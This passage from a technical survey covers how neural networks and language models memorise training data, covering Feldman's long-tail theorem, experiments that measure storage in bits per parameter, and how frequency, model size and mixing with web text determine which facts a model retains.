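In Feldman's model, every subtype draws its frequency at random from a list of possible frequencies. The learner may know the list, but it does not know which subtype has which frequency. It also cannot reliably work out a subtype's label from the labels of other subtypes. A subtype with frequency *f* appears exactly ℓ times in *n* examples with a probability proportional to *f*^ℓ (1 − *f*)^(*n*−ℓ). The average frequency of the subtypes that have appeared ℓ times is therefore

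τ(ℓ) = average of *f*^(ℓ+1) (1 − *f*)^(*n*−ℓ) ÷ average of *f*^ℓ (1 − *f*)^(*n*−ℓ)

where both averages run over the possible frequencies. Feldman proves that every learner satisfies

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + the sum over ℓ of τ(ℓ) × (number of subtypes seen ℓ times that the learner gets wrong)

Failing to fit an item seen once therefore adds τ(1) to the expected error. In Feldman's Zipfian example, with 50,000 possible items and 50,000 examples, τ(1) is about 0.47/50,000, more than five times the frequency of the rarest item. A learner that missed all of the roughly 8,500 items seen once would fail on about 8% of future queries (8,500 × 0.47/50,000) that it could have answered. With ten equally common classes, lucky guesses reduce this added error to about 7 percentage points, on top of a lowest achievable error of about 15%.

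Failing to memorise rare items can add a lot of error, even though many of them are nearly worthless. In another of Feldman's examples, half of all queries come from *n*/2 subtypes with frequency 1/*n*, and the other half from *n*²/2 subtypes with frequency 1/*n*². With *n* = 1,000, that makes 500 subtypes that each account for one query in a thousand, and 500,000 that each account for one in a million. A training set of 1,000 examples then has about 684 subtypes that appear once, 184 from the first group and 500 from the second. The 184 will account for 18% of future queries, and the 500 for only 0.05%. A learner that knew the frequencies could skip the 500 with almost no loss of accuracy, but one that didn't would have to store all 684 to be sure of keeping the 184.

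The argument depends on many subtypes having frequencies near 1/*n*, as they do in a long-tailed distribution. If every subtype were either much more common or much rarer than that, nearly all the items seen once would come from the very rare group, and Feldman shows that ignoring them would barely increase the generalisation error.

The same reasoning applies to mislabelled examples. When a subtype has only one example, the best learner fits its label if that label is more likely to be correct than any other, so it also fits such labels when they happen to be wrong. When a subtype has many examples, the learner can detect a wrong label from the others, and fitting it brings no benefit.

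Photographs of the same kind of bird are never identical, so memorising one is useful only if it changes the network's predictions for the others. Feldman proves that this happens in certain high-dimensional linear classifiers and argues that it is likely in deep networks. If the effect on the rest of the subtype is weaker, failing to memorise one photograph adds proportionally less error. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorisation can also help with new combinations of rare items.

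Any limit on memorisation reduces accuracy more where examples are scarce. Feldman compares two groups that each have ten classes and 5,000 subtypes in Zipfian proportions. The learner is limited so that training on an example can raise the probability of its correct label by at most one half. This limit adds about 1.5 percentage points to the error in a group with 50,000 examples and about 3.5 in a group with 10,000. Compressing a network can impose such a limit, and so can differential privacy, a guarantee that no single example changes the trained model much. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simple two-layer network that private training leaves a larger error on atypical examples than on the data as a whole.

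### When irrelevant detail has to stay

Feldman's theorem is about labels, which take only a few bits each. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proves that for some tasks an accurate learner must store most of the content of its examples, including detail that is useless for any query. The paper measures storage as the number of bits a trained model reveals about its training examples to someone who already knows the true distribution of the data.

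One of their tasks imitates text prediction. Each subtype has its own random string of *d* bits. A training example consists of the subtype's name, the beginning of its string up to a random point, and the next bit. Noise flips some of the bits. A query gives another noisy beginning of the same string, and the learner has to predict the next bit. If the learner has seen only one example of the subtype, any bit in that example could be the one it needs, so it has to store nearly all of them. It cannot tell which bits the noise has flipped, so it stores the errors too.

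Suppose there are 1,000 equally common subtypes, 1,000 training examples, and strings of 1,000 bits. About 368 subtypes appear exactly once, and their examples are about 500 bits long on average. A model has to store nearly all of the roughly 184,000 bits in these examples to get close to optimal accuracy. If the noise flips 11% of the bits, about half of the stored information describes where the flips occurred.

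In their other main task, each subtype fixes the values of a few of *d* yes-or-no features, the remaining features vary at random, and the learner has to name the subtype. From a single example, the learner can't tell which features are fixed, just as someone with one photograph of a rare bird can't tell whether the ring on its leg or the leaf behind it is typical of the species. As examples of a subtype accumulate, the learner can discard the features that vary, and the size of the smallest adequate model falls from a multiple of *d* to a multiple of log *d*, for a given number of subtypes.

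*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) likewise concludes that learning from a single relevant example requires memorisation in tasks with many yes-or-no features. Such theorems show that the model contains the information, without showing that anyone could extract it. But when Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers on artificial data from the feature task, their attacks recovered on average more than 97% of the bits of the examples that appeared alone.

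### Scarce room and unknown frequencies

The allocation rule drops rare items, while work by Feldman and by Brown and colleagues shows that dropping them reduces accuracy. These results are compatible because the allocation rule gives the best use of a fixed capacity, while the lower bounds give the loss in accuracy relative to the best that the data allow. A network that is too small cannot avoid this loss, but the allocation rule keeps it as low as possible.

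Ranking items by their expected frequency τ(ℓ), in place of the unknown *p*ᵢ, combines the two. Since τ(ℓ) rises with ℓ, items seen more often still come first. Feldman's Zipfian training set has roughly 4,500 items that appear more than once and 8,500 that appear once. A learner with room for all 13,000 labels should store them. With room for only 4,500, it should store those of the repeated items. By Feldman's formula, leaving out the rest adds 8% to the expected error. Between these two capacities, each additional label stored lowers the expected error by 0.47/50,000.

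Not knowing the frequencies also wastes room. In the example with 684 lone items, a learner that knew the frequencies would need 184 places to keep the useful ones. With the same number of places, a learner that did not know them would keep only about 50 useful items on average, because it would have no frequency-based reason to prefer one lone item to another. If a small network keeps some of these items and loses others, something other than frequency must explain it, such as how much of an item the network can already predict or when the item appeared during training.

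The results of Brown and colleagues imply that lone examples are at a further disadvantage when capacity is limited. A subtype with many examples is worth more than a lone example, and it can also take fewer bits to store, because the learner can discard what varies between its examples. With a lone example, the learner has to store the irrelevant detail along with the rest.

Training minimises the loss on the training set, which can differ from the expected loss on new queries. An item seen once in the training set has a relative frequency of 1/*n* there, whether or not it will come up again. Storing the number in the boathouse notice lowers the training loss as much as storing any other seven random digits that appear once, even though the number may be useless for predicting future text. The ranking by number of exposures is the same for both losses, but a network with spare room can lower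 its training loss by storing details that will never help with new queries.

All of these arguments simplify the data and the learner. The allocation rule assumes optimal storage and known frequencies, but training guarantees neither. The lower bounds apply to every learner, but they require a large share of lone items, and Feldman's also requires enough subtypes with frequencies near 1/*n*. With enough examples of every subtype, both the loss of accuracy that Feldman describes and the storage that Brown and colleagues show is necessary largely disappear.

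Independence is the least realistic assumption for text, where facts about one person or place often help to predict others. Brown and colleagues call it a significant simplification for language and images, but they expect weaker versions of their results to hold without it. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026), which also studies limited capacity with Zipfian frequencies, leaves out attention and long contexts. The theory also takes the capacity *C* as given, but for a trained network it has to be measured.

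## Experiments on random data: how many bits a network stores

Researchers measure a network's capacity by training it on random data. Random tokens follow no pattern, so storing some of them does not help predict the rest. A network can therefore only beat chance on its training data by memorising. Researchers also know the true distribution exactly and can use it as the baseline.

### Filling a network with random strings

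Morris and colleagues built their datasets from a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens and drew every token independently, with equal probabilities. Each token contains log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence of 64 tokens contains 704. For a dataset of *N* sequences,

stored bits = 704*N* − total code length under the trained model

The result ranges from zero for a model that has learned nothing to nearly 704*N* for one that has the whole dataset by heart.

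The experiments used GPT-type networks with one to eight layers and about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, trained on datasets of many sizes. Each run consisted of a million gradient updates, each on 2,048 sequences. When the dataset was small, a network stored all of it, so the number of stored bits rose in proportion to the number of sequences. Beyond a certain dataset size, the total levelled off at an amount roughly proportional to the number of parameters, about 3.6 bits per parameter.

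One network, with eight layers and a width of 256, has 6.86 million parameters, and the amount it stored levelled off at about 25.1 million bits. At 704 bits per sequence, this is equivalent to about 35,600 complete sequences, which contain 2.3 million tokens. The network therefore uses about three parameters for each random token it stores.

Given more sequences than that, a network came much closer to storing a little of each than to storing some whole and dropping the rest. In one run, a network with room for about 3.75 million bits trained on 16,384 random sequences, which contain 11.5 million. The code lengths of the training sequences formed a single bell curve that overlapped only slightly with the curve for unseen sequences. The network had therefore stored something about nearly every sequence, but it had room for only about 229 of the 704 bits in an average sequence, far too few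 to reproduce it. The allocation rule does not rank equally common items of equal length, and this network does not seem to have favoured some over others.

To check the capacity estimate, Morris and colleagues kept the number of sequences at 4,096 and varied their length from 4 to 256 tokens. The network stored nearly all the data until it reached capacity. The amount stored then levelled off where the estimate predicted, with an average error of 1.7%.

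Numerical precision had little effect on how much the networks stored. They stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters.

All these figures are lower bounds, because training may miss the best parameters or stop too early. Each run presented about 2 billion sequences, so each sequence appeared roughly 500 times in a dataset of 4 million and 250 times in one of 8 million. In one set of runs, models trained on datasets of these two sizes stored about 82% and 55% as much as models trained on smaller ones. Morris and colleagues expect that more training would have closed the gap.

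### Invented people and real companies

A language model can also store a fact without storing any particular sentence that expresses it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this with biographies of invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and gender, which together contain 47.6 bits. The name added about seven more bits in a dataset of a million people. Only names and attributes counted towards the total. The researchers wrote the biographies from sentence templates and chose new ones for almost every exposure, so there was no fixed wording to memorise.

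After 1,000 exposures per person, the best networks at every size from 1 million to 500 million parameters stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, a network with 100 million parameters can store the data for about 3.8 million people. After only 100 exposures, the best networks stored about 1 bit per parameter.

With 1,000 exposures, the network's design hardly mattered, and even transformers without MLP layers came close to 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, removing the MLPs lowered storage by a factor of more than 1.5, and GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as the newer LLaMA and Mistral designs. So these design choices seem to affect how fast a network stores facts more than how many it can eventually hold. Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded the parameters of trained networks. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 lost almost nothing, so the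 networks stored about a quarter of what the counting bound allows for 8-bit parameters. Rounding to 4 bits cut storage to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

Other text in the training data can make a network store far fewer useful facts than it has capacity for. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as much "junk" text, the amount the network stored about the biographies fell by a factor of 20 if it saw each one 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if it saw each one 1,000 times. When they put a special marker in front of every biography, the drop at 100 exposures was only a factor of 2.

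Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used real facts instead, mainly records of Chinese companies such as founding dates and registration numbers. They define a network's capacity as the largest number of facts it can be given while still reproducing 95% of them exactly. For a given length of training, capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters outside the embedding table. It also grew with more passes through the data, levelling off at about 1,000. With fewer than about 35 passes, the networks hardly ever reproduced 95% of the facts.

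Lu and colleagues estimate from similar runs on Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion facts, that storing all of it would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes, or about 67 parameters per fact. This figure is hard to convert into bits precisely because real facts are partly guessable. For example, a company's name may include the name of its region, which narrows down its longitude.

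These networks seldom saved capacity by storing related facts together. Learning to go from a company to its registration number and back took about as much capacity as learning the two directions for different companies. Only closely matched facts, such as a company's type and its type code, took less capacity to store together. Later training could also erase facts almost completely. A network trained to name each book's author got 76% right, but another that went on to learn companies' longitudes could no longer name any of the authors.

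### The narrowest network that stores every fact

In all these experiments, storage grew in proportion to the number of parameters. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that storage grows much faster when researchers train the network for long enough and tune the settings properly. They searched for the smallest network that gets every fact right.

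Each fact is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Paris, capital of, France". With *n* entities and three relations, there are *N* = 3*n* questions, and the answer to each is a random choice among the *n* entities. The facts therefore contain *N* log₂ *n* bits. Every entity has its own token, and the transformer has one layer.

For each dataset, the search starts at a width of 32 and halves it until training fails, then tries widths between the last success and the first failure. If 32 is too narrow, it doubles the width instead. Training succeeds if, within 40,000 updates, the network answers every question correctly for 50 updates in a row. Each update uses every fact. A tuning program repeats the search for 120 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate (the size of the gradient steps) and how it declines over time, with three random starting points for each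 combination.

The smallest sufficient width rose from about 3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920. The best fit was

width = 2.756 ln(*N* + 80.6) − 10.09

so each doubling of a large dataset adds about two dimensions. A statistical test rejected a power law, although it could not have done so without the datasets above 6,240 facts. Outside the embedding table, the number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width, and so only as (log *N*)². On this count, storage is far better than linear.

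That count leaves out the embedding table, which has a row for every entity and relation. For the largest dataset, the table contains 99% of the network's parameters. The other 4,617 parameters would have to store 152 bits each to hold the roughly 700,000 bits in the facts. A 16-bit or 32-bit number can't hold that much, so most of the information has to be in the table. When Basareh and colleagues include the table, they get 2.18 bits per parameter for this dataset. Across the six datasets with at least 1,560 facts, the figure stays between 2.04 and 2.19.

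Linear storage is enough to explain the logarithm. Each entity is the subject of three facts, which contain 3 log₂ *n* bits in total, and adds one row to the table. The length of the row equals the network's width. If each number in the row stores 2.2 bits, the network needs a width of (3 log₂ *n*)/2.2. For the largest dataset, which has 16,640 entities, this gives 19, the same width the search found. The number of facts can grow exponentially with the width because every new entity adds a row to the table, as in the construction by Ravfogel and colleagues.

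A further experiment kept the number of facts at 9,216 but changed the mix from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations. This made the table 48 times shorter, and the smallest sufficient width rose from 6 to 45. But counting all parameters, the first network stores about 2.2 bits per parameter and the last about 1.8.

Depth helped less than width. At a fixed width of 8, networks stored 730 facts with one layer, 2,560 with four and 4,850 with sixteen. Deeper networks might have stored more with longer training, since their successful runs typically used 77% to 91% of the allowed updates, compared with 51% for a single layer. But a larger dataset again comes with a longer table, and when the table's parameters are included, storage was about 2.0 bits per parameter with one layer, 2.4 with four and 1.9 with sixteen. The claim of better-than-linear storage therefore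 holds for width and for the parameters outside the table, but not for the network as a whole.

### Random labels on images

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, asked how the capacity of convolutional image networks grows with their width. They trained the networks on between 3,125 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, and on arrays of random pixels. They recorded how much of the training set networks of eight different widths could fit within 100 passes through it.

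With fixed training settings, the width needed grew roughly as the number of pictures to the power 0.4 for real pictures with random labels, and to the power 0.5 to 0.7 for random pixels. The number of parameters in these networks grows roughly as the square of the width, so an exponent of 0.5 means a constant number of labels per parameter. The number of labels stored therefore grew slightly faster than the number of parameters for real pictures, and in proportion to it or more slowly for random pixels. These exponents are rough because each setting was run only once and some networks were still learning after 100 passes.

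Twenty networks memorised the same random labels from different starting points. Their predictions for new pictures differed widely, even though each network was by then making them with high confidence, so the networks had not learned a hidden rule in the labels.

Each picture needed fewer exposures when there were more pictures to learn. By Attri and Guth's fit, a wide network needed about 59 exposures per picture to learn 95% of 3,125 random labels, but only about 36 to learn 95% of 50,000. This may largely be a start-up effect, since the fitted curve is equivalent to about 700 gradient updates at the start plus a fixed number of exposures per picture. The number of initial updates was nearly the same for true labels, random labels and random pixels. A network may also become better at memorising in general. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports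 that memorising random sequences reduces the exposures a transformer needs for new ones.

### Why the estimates disagree

The highest estimate, about 5 bits per parameter, comes from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time with the same weights. In *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) trained these networks to reproduce random yes-or-no labels for random inputs. A tuning program made more than a thousand training runs for each network size and chose the number of inputs.

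At the other extreme, Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that small transformers stored 0.785 bits per parameter when trained to memorise a randomly assigned label for each string of four random tokens.

| Study | What counts as stored | Exposures per item | Bits per parameter, embeddings included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | Yes-or-no labels | Varied by the tuning program | About 5 |
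| Morris and colleagues | Every token of a random sequence | About 20,000 or more when the data just fill the network | About 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Answers, all of them correct | Up to 40,000 | 2.0 to 2.2 for larger datasets |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Names and attributes | 1,000 | 2 to 2.3 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Names and attributes | 100 | About 1 |
| Song and Ye | Labels of token strings | Up to 5,000 | 0.785 |

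Differences in the number of exposures explain part of the spread. In the biography experiments, networks stored twice as much after 1,000 exposures as after 100. Song and Ye found that the number of passes needed to memorise random labels grows exponentially with the share of the network's capacity that the labels take up. By their fit, memorising a dataset takes about 37 passes if it fills a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 if it fills half.

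Training settings matter at least as much. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the number of facts per update, doubling the dataset multiplied the required width by about 1.7 instead of adding about two dimensions. They also found that choosing the facts for each update at random caused sudden setbacks in training, so they used all the facts every time. Song and Ye's low figure is probably due largely to two settings that hinder memorisation: strong weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each update, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

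The studies also differ in what they count. A network that had stored 10 of the 14 bits in every answer would fail Basareh and colleagues' test, but Morris and colleagues' measure would count all 10. In the biography experiments, a network can use capacity to store wording that is not counted. Networks trained on a single fixed biography per person scored slightly lower, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to memorised sentence structure.

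Leaving the embedding table out of the parameter count changes the result most, from 2.18 to 152 bits per parameter in the same network. Parameters in the table seem to store about as much as the others. In the smallest network of Morris and colleagues, the table contains about four fifths of the parameters, yet the network stored 3.93 bits per parameter, slightly above the average.

These differences do not fully explain the gap between 2.2 and 3.6. Basareh and colleagues allowed many exposures and tuned their networks more thoroughly than Morris and colleagues, yet found less storage. Their stricter test may account for some of the gap, and the network's design may account for more of it. A network of the newer OLMo-3 type stored 6,240 facts at a width of 6, whereas the GPT-2 type needed a width of about 14. The OLMo-3 network therefore stored about 2.7 bits per parameter if it has separate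 embedding tables for input and output, or about 5.3 if it has only one. The type of neuron also affected storage in recurrent networks, which dropped from about 5 bits per parameter to about 3.5 with ReLU neurons.

For large language models, a twofold difference in estimated capacity matters little, because either estimate allows far less than one bit per training token. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has room for about one bit per 500 tokens at 3.6 bits per parameter, or one per 940 tokens at 2 bits per parameter.

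### What random data leave out

These figures all come from conditions unlike those in which a language model is trained on a rare text. The networks stored 2 or more bits per parameter only after hundreds or thousands of exposures, while the boathouse notice may appear only once in training. The networks were also small, with at most 20 million parameters in the random-string experiments and about 500 million in the experiments on facts. Applying the figures to a model with 8 billion parameters is an extrapolation, and Morris and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other data, designs or training methods.

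Uniform random data also give a network nothing to generalise from. In real text, a network can learn one pattern instead of storing many separate items, so its capacity in bits does not determine how many sentences or facts it can reproduce. Basareh and colleagues found that even simple regularities reduced the width a network needed, such as every relation holding in both directions, as "sibling of" does.

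The main limitation of uniform random data for studying which items a network keeps is that all items are equally common. Basareh and colleagues also tried Zipfian frequencies and found that the required width grew in much the same way. But their test required the network to store every fact, and even the rarest fact appeared in every update, for up to 40,000 exposures. An experiment on which facts a network drops has to use unequal frequencies and a network too small to store them all.

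## Experiments on artificial data with unequal frequencies

### Random sequences in Zipfian proportions

In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, or 10 million bits in total. The sequences followed a Zipfian distribution, with the *k*-th most common appearing at a frequency proportional to 1/*k*. They trained each 12-layer network for 200,000 gradient updates on 256 sequences each, a total of about 51 million exposures. On average, the most common sequence accounts for about 4.2 million of these, the 1,000th for about 4,200, and the rarest for 42.

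The network predicts each bit from the bits before it, and a sequence counts as memorised when the network predicts 90% of its bits correctly. This test is stricter for rare sequences than for common ones, because even a network that has memorised every sequence cannot identify a rare one until the opening bits have ruled out the others. That takes about 17 bits, and the network will get about half of them wrong, so its accuracy on a rare sequence is only slightly above 90%.

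The networks memorised the sequences roughly in order of rank, so the last rank a network reached is a good summary of what it had stored. This rank grew in proportion to the number of parameters. Networks with 12 layers memorised about one sequence per 100 parameters, and networks with a single attention layer about one per 200. At 100 bits per sequence, that is about 1 bit and 0.5 bits per parameter, respectively.

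Morris and colleagues found that when sequences were equally common, a network trained on more data than it could hold stored about a third of each one. Here the networks completed the common sequences first, in line with the allocation rule. Lu and colleagues had already found that networks trained on real facts favour the frequent ones. Common sequences also had more exposures, so the order alone does not show that capacity was limited. But networks of different sizes had the same number of exposures, and a network twice as large completed sequences about twice as far down the frequency ranking.

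A model's threshold frequency is the relative frequency below which it fails to learn a sequence. According to the fit for 12-layer networks, a network with a million parameters learns roughly the 10,000 most frequent sequences, the rarest of which makes up one in 121,000 exposures. Doubling the number of parameters halves the threshold.

These networks stored far less than the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. The count included only memorised sequences, so it left out partial storage of rarer ones, and the training loss was still falling slowly at the end. Nguyen and colleagues also used one learning rate for all sizes, and the largest networks failed to converge with it. The finding that storage is proportional to network size is therefore more reliable than the measured amounts.

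### Fewer exposures for rarer sequences

Rarer sequences needed fewer exposures to be memorised, even though all the sequences were random, equally long and equally unpredictable. The number of exposures needed fell as *k*^(−0.7) in the 12-layer networks and as *k*^(−0.85) in the one-layer networks. A sequence ten times as far down the ranking therefore needed about a fifth as many exposures in the 12-layer networks and about a seventh as many in the one-layer networks. It came up a tenth as often, so the 12-layer networks took only about twice as many updates to memorise it.

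Nguyen and colleagues explain this by the time at which rare sequences reach the threshold. A rare sequence gets most of its exposures after the network has already memorised many others, and by then each exposure stores more. Suppose an exposure at update *t* stores *r*(*t*) bits. A sequence with probability *p*ₖ is then complete when, apart from a constant for the number of sequences per update,

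*p*ₖ × [*r*(1) + *r*(2) + … + *r*(*t*)] ≈ 100

If the exposures needed fall as *k*^(−α) and the frequencies as 1/*k*, this equation requires *r*(*t*) to grow as *t* to the power α/(1 − α). The power is about 2.3 for the 12-layer networks and 5.7 for the one-layer networks. Taken literally, these powers mean that doubling the training time multiplies the bits stored per exposure by 5 for the 12-layer networks and by 50 for the one-layer networks. The power is very sensitive to α when α is close to 1, so these numbers mainly show that the acceleration is large. The equation also assumes that none of the bits stored for a sequence are lost between exposures.

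The exponent was nearly the same for networks of every size, but in larger networks the improvement continued further down the ranking before levelling off. This partly explains why larger networks memorise faster as well as storing more.

A rare sequence needs fewer exposures than a common one to be memorised, but it takes longer to receive them. Common items therefore still have an advantage, though a smaller one than their number of exposures suggests.

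### What a change of dataset erases

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the networks had become better at memorising in general by replacing the entire dataset after 40,000 updates with 100,000 new random sequences in the same Zipfian proportions. Accuracy fell to chance, because nothing the networks had stored about the old sequences could help them predict the new ones. It then rose much faster than it had at the start of training, for both common and rare sequences. The largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new sequences after a single exposure.

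The one-layer networks learned faster, but after another 40,000 updates they had forgotten the original sequences. Those sequences now had a relative frequency of zero, so remembering them no longer lowered the training loss, however common they had once been.

The researchers then combined the attention weights from the end of training with the MLP weights saved just before the switch. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the original sequences better than chance. The old MLP weights must therefore have held information about particular sequences that was still usable with the new attention weights. Recovery was only partial, and the researchers tested only one-layer networks, so the result does not show that MLPs hold all such information.

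Other tests suggest that the attention layer had learned to identify a sequence from its opening, which helps with any sequence, and that the MLP stored how each one continues. Simple classifiers using the attention layer's output could distinguish 1,000 unseen sequences with an accuracy above 80% from early in training, but their accuracy stayed below 50% when they used the MLP's output. The researchers also copied networks at regular intervals during training, froze the copies' attention weights, and trained only the MLPs on new sequences. Copies from later in training learned the new sequences better.

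Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found a similar division with biographies of invented people. When they trained a network further on new people only, recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred updates, before the network had learned much about the new ones. The drop was larger when there were more new people. The attention patterns hardly changed, which suggests that the damage was in the MLPs. A small MLP with no attention layers reproduced the main effects. Mixing old biographies into the new training data helped to restore the lost recall but did not prevent the initial drop. When the population changed repeatedly, new people became easier to learn as training progressed.

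### Biographies in competition with web text

The random sequences compete for capacity only with each other, but facts in a real training set also compete with ordinary prose, whose patterns a network can go on learning almost indefinitely. In 2025, another group of researchers studied this competition by mixing synthetic biographies into web text. The mixing ratio is the biographies' share of the training data.

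A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 30% or less of its training data, but about 80% when they made up 40%. That increase made the biographies only about 1.6 times as common relative to the web text, which formed the rest of the data. Longer training did not compensate for a low share of biographies. At 20%, recall stayed near zero even after hundreds or thousands of exposures per biography. By contrast, Allen-Zhu and Li's best networks, which trained on biographies alone, stored about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures.

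The researchers attribute the jump to the way a network with limited capacity divides its room between the two kinds of data. They prove a threshold for an ideal learner, which reaches the lowest loss that its capacity of *M* bits allows. The argument is the general allocation rule with web text as the competing use of space. Language models' loss on ordinary text usually follows a scaling law, a formula in which the loss falls as a power of model size:

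web loss = *L*₀ + *A* × *M*^(−*a*)

Here *L*₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and *A* and *a* are constants. The slope of this curve gives the value of one more bit about web text, which is *aA* × *M*^(−(*a*+1)). If the mixing ratio is *r*, web text makes up 1 − *r* of the data, so that bit lowers the total loss by (1 − *r*) times as much. A bit about a fact lowers the total loss by *f*, the number of times the fact occurs per token of training data. The ideal learner therefore starts to store the fact only when

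*f* > (1 − *r*) × *aA* × *M*^(−(*a*+1))

The right-hand side is the threshold frequency. For a given mixing ratio, it is proportional to *M*^(−(*a*+1)).

Equally common biographies all cross the threshold at the same mixing ratio, so recall jumps instead of rising gradually. As the learner stores them, less room remains for web text, and each bit used for web text becomes more valuable. The learner stops storing biographies when a bit is equally valuable for either use, or when no biographies are left. If the biographies take up only a small part of the capacity, the value of a bit used for web text hardly changes, so the learner stores nearly all of them or nearly none.

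The same formula gives a threshold in model size. At a fixed mixing ratio, a small increase in model size can raise the share of biographies memorised from almost none to most, because a larger model gains less from using its last bits of capacity on web text. A large model may therefore learn many facts from a mixture and a small model hardly any, so tests on small models can be misleading.

The researchers tested the formula against the thresholds of trained models. With *a* = 0.283, they predicted that the threshold would be proportional to model size to the power −1.283. The fitted power was −1.152, so doubling a model's size divides its threshold by about 2.2, compared with the predicted 2.4. The agreement is fairly close for a theory that assumes ideal learning and does not account for the network's design.

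For the random sequences, the exponent was −1, and the allocation rule explains the difference. If items have frequencies proportional to *k*^(−*s*) and a network stores them in order of frequency, the last rank it reaches is proportional to its capacity *C*, so the threshold is proportional to *C*^(−*s*). Zipfian sequences have *s* = 1, which gives the exponent of −1. Pan and colleagues found that for *s* above 1, the remaining loss falls as *C*^(−(*s*−1)). Web text whose loss falls with the exponent *a* therefore behaves like a list of items with *s* = *a* + 1. The value of its patterns falls a little faster with rank than that of the random sequences, so its threshold also falls faster as capacity grows.

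The researchers also looked for thresholds in released language models, using PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying popularity. Popularity, which can be measured by visits to Wikipedia pages, stands in for the unknown frequency in the training data. Larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects, and the popularity they required fell roughly as a power of their size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes a similar cut-off, using questions in seven tiers from well-known to obscure subjects. Accuracy in each tier follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the number of parameters, and even the largest models do poorly on the rarer tiers. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the subfield and a real work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations.

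Comparisons between released models are weaker evidence than the controlled mixtures, because the models differ in training data and length of training as well as size, and because page visits are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in text.

### Learning more from fewer biographies

Because of the threshold, a model can learn more facts from a small share of its training data if some of those facts are removed. When the researchers discarded some of the biographies at random and kept the mixing ratio the same, each remaining biography came up more often, and the model learned more of them in total.

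Suppose a million equally common biographies each have 60% of the threshold frequency. The model learns almost none of them. Discarding half raises each of the other 500,000 to 120% of the threshold, and the model can then learn most of them. Discarding more would be wasteful, since the rest are already common enough.

*Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) found that pruning also helps when the facts contain more information than the network can hold. In that case, networks recall fewer facts than they have room for. The loss function probably explains part of this. Suppose all answers are equally common and contain 10 bits each, and the network has room for half of the total. Storing half the answers in full gives the same loss as storing half of each answer. But the network would get half the answers right in the first case and only one in 32 in the second, where it has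 to guess the missing 5 bits.

According to Ye and colleagues, recall falls further below the capacity limit when the facts' frequencies are very unequal, for example when they follow a power law. Their method uses the training loss to choose a smaller set of facts with more even frequencies. On partly synthetic data, this raised recall to the limit. They also trained a GPT-2 model with 110 million parameters on Wikipedia text with annotated facts. It memorised 1.3 times as many facts with this method as with ordinary training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on all the data.

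A trained network evidently wastes some of its capacity on facts it never fully learns, and removing the rarest facts from the training data frees some of that capacity. A learner that followed the allocation rule would gain nothing from their removal.

### Scarce room or slow learning

A network may fail to learn a rare item because its limited capacity is taken up by other items, or because training ended too early. If training ended too early, more updates should allow the network to learn the item. If capacity is the limit, more updates should make little difference, but a larger network should learn it.

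Slow learning can look like a threshold. Zucchet and colleagues trained transformers, by default with 44 million non-embedding parameters, on biographies of invented people and tested them on new wordings of the same facts. The networks soon learned how common each answer was, such as which birthplaces were frequent, but their recall of individual people stayed near zero for a long time before it began to rise. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, so it lasted for a roughly constant number of exposures per person. A network whose training ended during the plateau would seem unable to learn the facts.

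The delay came largely from the attention layers. Until these layers learn to carry information from a person's name to where the network must answer, errors in the answer do little to correct what the MLPs store about that name. The researchers tested this by saving one network's attention patterns at different points in its training and imposing them on a second network as it trained from scratch. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the second network had no plateau. Like the one-layer networks with random sequences, these networks first had to learn a general skill and could then store particular items much faster.

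Unequal frequencies shortened the plateau, because the network could learn the skill from people who appeared often. With 16,000 updates and the *k*th most common person appearing with frequency proportional to *k*^(−*s*), the plateau was shortest when *s* was between 0.6 and 0.8. More unequal frequencies lengthened it again, probably because the network fitted the few most common people too closely. After the plateau, equal frequencies were best, since the network learned the rarest people most slowly. Zucchet and colleagues therefore trained networks on a small group first and on everyone afterwards. These networks stored more than those trained with any fixed distribution the researchers tried.

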